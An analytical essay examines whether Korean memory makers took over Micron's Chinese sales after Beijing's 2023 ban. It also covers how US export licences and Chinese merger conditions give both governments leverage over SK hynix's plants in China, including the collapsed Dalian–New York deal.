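The Korean sales units grew faster than Micron did in China, as one would expect if they were taking some of its business. But the gap could have other explanations. TrendForce credits much of the growth to Chinese government subsidies for consumers who traded in old products for new ones. Chinese manufacturers also stockpiled memory after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, because they feared tariffs. Samsung was also selling China older generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM),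 the stacked DRAM used beside AI processors.

The size of the increase is a stronger reason to doubt that the ban drove it. The two Korean sales units together took in about 19.6 trillion won more in 2024 than in 2023. At the exchange rate TechNode used, that is about $14 billion, more than seven times the $1.9 billion of Micron's business at risk. Applying Micron's percentage to its higher fiscal 2024 revenue raises the amount at risk to $3.1 billion, still less than a quarter of the increase. Even if SK hynix and Samsung had taken every order Micron feared losing, most of their growth would have come from elsewhere.

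A convincing test would compare quarterly sales of Korean server memory to Chinese infrastructure operators with sales to other Chinese buyers. If the ban diverted orders, sales to the operators should have risen faster than sales to the other buyers, beginning in the second half of 2023. None of these published totals separates the two groups.

### The effect of US export controls

US export controls may have been reducing Korean chip sales to China at the same time. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024), published in the Korea Development Institute's economics journal, estimates the effect using monthly South Korean export records from January 2018 to March 2024, broken down by detailed product code.

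They look for an unusual change in exports of controlled products to China and Hong Kong after each round of US rules. They remove three other influences: how much of each product a country normally buys, anything that affects all exports to that country in a given month, and anything that affects a product in every market that month. The third adjustment would remove the effect of a worldwide fall in DRAM prices, for instance.

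Kim and Cho found that after the controls of October 2022, South Korea's exports of the affected chips to China were 13.7 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, and its exports of memory chips were 31.9 per cent lower. The price per unit of memory fell by 34.6 per cent, but the quantity did not change by a statistically significant amount. So South Korea seems to have sold China roughly as many memory chips as before, but cheaper ones. Kim and Cho found no significant effect on exports from the rules of 2020 or October 2023.

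The controls may not explain all of this. About 92 per cent of South Korea's chip exports to China and Hong Kong carried one of the American control classifications, which leaves few other chips for comparison. A classified chip also doesn't necessarily need a licence, and ordinary server DRAM generally didn't. Sales of HBM, which is far more expensive than ordinary DRAM, were also growing quickly in 2023, mainly outside China. If customs officials recorded both under the same product code, the average price of exports to China would have fallen behind the average elsewhere even if the controls had no effect.

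Chorzempa (2023), in *How US chip controls on China benefit and cost Korean firms*, concluded instead that the controls largely did not affect Korean chip sales to China. The two views may be compatible. American rules kept Chinese companies from buying the best AI processors, and companies with fewer of those would also have needed less of the expensive memory used with them.

Kim and Cho's result cannot rule out backfilling, which they were not testing for. The Micron ban began seven months into the period over which they measure the effect of the October 2022 controls. Any orders that moved from Micron to Korean factories would have pushed exports up while the controls pushed them down, and the estimate combines the two effects.

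### The Chinese alternative

Some of Micron's lost sales probably went to Chinese chipmakers rather than to SK hynix or Samsung. Beijing wants infrastructure operators to buy Chinese chips, and they have more reason than most Chinese buyers to follow official preferences. Reuters named the Chinese companies YMTC and CXMT, along with Samsung and SK hynix, as beneficiaries of Micron's absence from the data centre boom. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Exits China Server Chips* (2025) lists the same four companies, but it cites Reuters for them, so it isn't independent evidence.

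Liu (2026), in *Micron posts record revenue on AI surge*, reports that the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC are gaining market share in DRAM and NAND respectively, while the established companies still dominate HBM. But memory has been scarce in 2026, so buyers who can't get enough from the three big suppliers have a reason to try a Chinese one whether or not Micron is banned. Overall market share also includes chips for phones and personal computers, so it doesn't show who supplies the servers of a Chinese bank or power company.

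Most likely, Korean companies took most of the server DRAM orders at first, and CXMT could compete for more as it expanded. YMTC was in a better position to replace Micron's storage chips early on, although the American sanctions of late 2022 had made it harder for YMTC to expand.

### What SK hynix gained

SK hynix's sales in China recovered strongly, but most of the company's growth came from elsewhere. Its Wuxi sales unit took in about 5 trillion won more in 2024 than in 2023, while the whole company's revenue rose by 33 trillion. The unit's share of SK hynix's revenue fell from about 24 per cent to about 20 per cent. The Korea Times' *SK hynix becomes most profitable Korean company in Q4 2024* (2025) reports that annual HBM revenue grew more than 4.5 times and that sales of solid-state drives for data centres and other businesses quadrupled.

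If SK hynix had taken all $1.9 billion of Micron's business at risk, it would have gained about 2.6 trillion won, or 8 per cent of its revenue growth in 2024. The share would be about 13 per cent if the estimate used Micron's higher fiscal 2024 revenue. A former Samsung official told The Korea Times (2023) that the ban was unlikely to benefit the two Korean companies hugely, which was a good forecast for SK hynix.

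By 2025 SK hynix earned far more revenue from the United States than from China. Bizhankook's *SK Hynix Revenue from 'Single Customer' Increases 2.1x* (2026), which draws on the company's annual business report, gives revenue of 66.9 trillion won from the United States and 19.1 trillion from China, out of a total of 97.1 trillion. The difference between this China figure and the Wuxi figure does not measure a year's growth, because the first covers a region and the second a subsidiary. A single customer, widely believed to be the AI chip company Nvidia, accounted for 23.3 trillion won, more than all of China.

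## What power do Washington and Beijing hold over SK hynix's business in China?

Washington can keep American equipment out of SK hynix's Chinese factories, while Beijing can restrict what the company sells in China and attach conditions to its deals there. The factories would be harder to replace than the customers, because a new memory plant takes years to build and costs billions of dollars.

SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and NAND in Dalian, a port in the north-east. News reports in 2023 commonly put about 40 per cent of its DRAM output at Wuxi and about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND output at Samsung's plant in Xi'an. In *SK hynix's China eSSD Business Hits Turning Point* (2026), TrendForce expected China to account for 35 to 40 per cent of SK hynix's NAND capacity in 2026.

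*'솔리다임 빼면 3위' SK하이닉스의 속사정* (Kwon, 2026) reports that SK hynix had 22 per cent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, and that 9 of those 22 percentage points came from Solidigm, the American subsidiary that relies on Dalian for its chips. Without Solidigm, SK hynix would have shipped less NAND than YMTC.

### Why a memory plant needs new tools

Memory makers compete mainly on cost per bit, which they lower by replacing equipment. If a new process puts 50 per cent more data on each silicon wafer and adds 10 per cent to the wafer's cost, the cost per bit falls to 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 73 per cent of what it was. A plant that cannot upgrade has to sell at the same market price with costs more than a third higher. It can keep operating for a while, especially in a shortage, but it will be among the first to lose money when prices fall.

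Losing spare parts and servicing would hurt much sooner, because chipmaking tools wear out parts constantly and the toolmakers' own engineers do much of the maintenance. Kwon (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* that the Dalian plant uses machines from three big American suppliers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. Washington can therefore let a plant run but not improve, or make it difficult to run at all.

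### From exemption to annual licence

SK hynix took over the Dalian plant in December 2021, when it paid Intel the first $7 billion for its NAND and solid-state drive business (SK hynix, 2021). Less than ten months later, in October 2022, the United States restricted equipment exports. The controls depended on what a plant in China made, so they covered Korean-owned factories as well as Chinese ones. The Commerce Department then gave SK hynix and Samsung a one-year exemption.

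That exemption was still in effect in April 2023, when Washington asked Seoul to discourage backfilling. SK hynix surely knew that the same government would soon decide whether its plants could keep buying tools. But the timing doesn't show that American officials offered an extension in return for restraint over Micron, or threatened to withhold one.

In October 2023 the department replaced the exemption with validated end user (VEU) status, which had no fixed end date and let suppliers ship approved items to the plants without separate licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, attributed the decision to close consultation with South Korea. Its announcement does not mention Micron.

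VEU status came with duties that could, in principle, have helped US officials prevent backfilling. A VEU company must use the goods only for civil purposes, keep records, report to the US government and get its prior approval of customers. Officials could therefore have objected to a Chinese telecoms operator that was replacing Micron. But the bureau presents these duties as protection against the misuse of American technology, and an ordinary civilian buyer of server memory would not obviously raise that concern. Gallagher had wanted the department to use its licences against backfilling. The announced duties contain no such condition, though any private understanding would not appear in them.

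The Trump administration withdrew the status on 29 August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called it a "Biden-era loophole" and said the change would put the companies on a par with their competitors. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the bureau argued that no American-owned chip plant in China had the same privilege. That argument is weaker for memory chips, since Micron had no major manufacturing base in China to equip.

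The Bureau of Industry and Security published the formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), on 2 September. It took effect 120 days later, on 31 December, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. The rule also withdrew Intel's authorisation for China, although Intel had already sold the Dalian plant to SK hynix.

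The bureau said it would license the equipment that existing plants needed to keep operating, but did not intend to license equipment for expansion or upgrades. On 30 December two unnamed people told Reuters that Samsung and SK hynix had received annual licences for 2026 (The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, 2025). *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that the licences limit quantities.

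Annual licences give Washington more power than the VEU status did, even if it approves the same shipments. To cut off a VEU plant, the government had to publish a rule, give notice and explain itself. Now it can leave an application unanswered. SK hynix also has to plan investments that take years to pay back while its permission lasts only one year.

### A request and a binding rule

The 2023 request about Micron was not legally binding, unlike the HBM rule that the Commerce Department issued in December 2024. That rule required a licence to export HBM to China, including HBM that a foreign company made abroad with American technology. It therefore covered HBM that SK hynix made in South Korea, regardless of the Korean government's position.

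The rule defines HBM by how much data a memory stack can move per second for each square millimetre of its area, with a threshold of 2 gigabytes. SK hynix's lawyers can check a product against that threshold before it ships, and American investigators can check it afterwards. A company that ships without a required licence risks fines and criminal prosecution.

The Micron request offered no such test, because nobody could reliably tell which Korean sales had replaced Micron's.

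The HBM rule wouldn't have prevented backfilling either, because it did not cover ordinary server DRAM. It was meant to keep Chinese companies from building powerful AI processors. To turn the Micron request into law, Washington would have needed to control sales of a common commodity, or sales to a class of customers that Beijing had not fully identified.

### Beijing's hold

China accounted for about a fifth of SK hynix's revenue in 2025, and Beijing showed with Micron that it could close part of that market through a security review. Doing the same to SK hynix would hurt China more, because Micron is already shut out of critical infrastructure. Operators of that infrastructure would have only Samsung left among the three big memory chip suppliers, plus Chinese producers that are still expanding.

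Beijing has a more detailed hold on the company through competition law. In October 2020, SK hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business for $9 billion, which required approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). According to *The General Administration of Market Supervision attached restrictive conditions* (2021), an English translation of the decision, SK hynix filed in December 2020. SAMR judged the papers incomplete, began its review the following March and later extended it. The company withdrew its application in September 2021 and filed again, and SAMR approved the purchase on 22 December, about a year after the first filing.

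SAMR was concerned about enterprise drives, the solid-state drives used in data centre servers. In 2020 the two businesses together had 50 to 55 per cent of Chinese sales of drives with a PCIe connection, and 55 to 60 per cent of those with the older SATA connection. SAMR also measured concentration with a standard index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A merger raises that index by twice the product of the merging companies' shares.

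The increases allow a rough check of SAMR's case. In the world PCIe market the index rose by 681 points, which implies that the smaller partner had about 10 to 12 per cent. By SAMR's count, the merger reduced the main competitors there from three to two, so it had a real reason to worry. In the Chinese SATA market the index rose by only 190 points, which implies that the smaller partner had less than 2 per cent, so the merger barely changed a market that the other partner already dominated.

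SAMR approved the purchase on six conditions. SK hynix may not charge Chinese buyers more for these drives than the average price of the previous 24 months, on the same terms of trade. It had to keep expanding its output of them for five years and to help another company enter the market. It must keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It may not force customers to buy only from SK hynix or to take bundled products, and it may not coordinate prices, output or sales volumes with its main competitors in China.

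All six conditions applied in 2023. SK hynix could not ask SAMR to lift them until five years had passed, and they stay in force until SAMR agrees to lift them. Several were directly relevant to the American request, though SAMR had written them well before the Micron ban. If SK hynix had turned away Chinese customers because they used to buy from Micron, SAMR could have called that discrimination. SAMR could also have treated an agreement between SK hynix and Samsung to limit their sales as coordination on sales volumes.

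The conditions did not oblige SK hynix to take over Micron's orders. The duty to expand covered enterprise drives, while much of Micron's business was in DRAM, and SK hynix could have sold the extra drives outside China. The duty to supply on fair terms may be broader. In the translated decision it applies to "all products", but China Justice Observer's *China Approves SK Hynix's Intel Partial Business Takeover* (2022) summarises it as covering "all related sales". If it does apply to all products, SAMR could have objected if SK hynix had refused to sell DRAM.

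The expansion duty is also in tension with American policy, since Washington doesn't want Dalian to grow. SAMR didn't specify a plant, so SK hynix can satisfy both governments, but only by making more drives with chips from outside Dalian.

The five years end on 22 December 2026. TrendForce expects SK hynix to apply for release, which would let it charge Chinese data centres higher prices. If SAMR keeps the price cap, Chinese AI companies get cheaper storage, but YMTC and other Chinese drive makers have to compete with SK hynix's capped prices.

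China may soon gain another means of pressure. A draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export the technology for bonding wafers in 3D NAND, according to *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). Manufacturers use this technique to join memory cells and control circuits made on separate wafers. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly arranged to license YMTC's patents, so Beijing could hold up their use of a Chinese technology much as Washington holds up their use of American tools. The draft also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips or drives.

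Beijing has little reason to damage the Korean factories themselves, which employ Chinese workers and supply Chinese customers. Like SK hynix, it wanted the factories to keep their VEU status. When Washington withdrew that status, MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused it of acting selfishly and using export controls as a tool.

### The bargain over Dalian and New York

In 2026 SK hynix tried to use the prospect of American factories to get more equipment into Dalian. It had built a second production building there, Mod B, in 2023, but left it partly empty because of the memory slump. By 2026 NAND was scarce and expensive, and Solidigm wanted to fill the space.

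Solidigm was also considering two NAND plants in Marcy, in upstate New York, at a cost of about $45 billion, which might eventually have risen to $100 billion. In October Reuters reported that SK hynix had made the project conditional on permission to equip its plant in Dalian. Output from Dalian would help pay for the New York plants and would supply customers until those plants opened.

Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended one of the first meetings, and a person familiar with the talks said officials seemed excited about the investment. Solidigm worked with the department to rewrite its licence applications several times.

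But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, repeated at a meeting in late October that the United States did not want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade capacity. The Commerce Department never formally refused the licence. SK hynix would also have needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on investment in China, and Treasury officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did.

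The argument was partly about what counted as "expansion". TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) explains that SK hynix maintained that filling a cleanroom it had built in 2023 would add no capacity. Kwon reported that the company told Reuters it was installing equipment in Mod B with American approval and was not seeking to increase capacity.

That definition is reasonable if capacity means floor space, but floor space alone doesn't produce chips. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that the company needed to raise output in Dalian and make more advanced NAND there to fund the American plants. SK hynix could hardly promise extra revenue from Dalian while denying that the plant would produce more. Kessler's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, though it leaves open whether allowing a small expansion in China would have been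 a fair exchange for two large factories in New York.

On 23 October, SK hynix stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm that could have raised money for the project. It cited market conditions, and South Korean authorities had raised concerns about the interests of existing shareholders.

On 4 December 2026, two people told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul confirmed it and blamed the Trump administration for failing to clear a path for the investment. The Commerce Department had still not granted the additional licences that day, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Solidigm ended its option to lease the land and said it was looking at possible sites around the world, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory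 Plans* (2026).

The missing licences were probably not the only reason. One of Reuters' sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed. The Korea Times reported that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and that the research firm TrendForce forecast a surplus in 2027 after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. A surplus would give the company less reason to fill its Dalian plant or commit $45 billion elsewhere. Anthony Picente, the local county executive, said Solidigm could not get everything it needed in place, and noted that a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year.

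SK hynix may revive the offer if prices recover. For now it has neither the New York plants nor the extra tools for Dalian. It also needs a separate licence to maintain the existing Dalian operation in 2027, and the two sides were still negotiating that licence in early November. The licence matters more in the short run because the plant's current output depends on it.

Both Korean companies have been spending more on their Chinese NAND plants. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that they planned to upgrade existing lines through 2027, even though their future access to Western tools had become less certain. Buying tools early makes sense when next year's permission is uncertain. Chinese equipment is a possible substitute, and YMTC's progress suggests that such equipment can produce advanced NAND. But SK hynix would have to test each replacement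 machine in a production process designed around American ones, and the Treasury's investment restrictions might still apply to the purchase.
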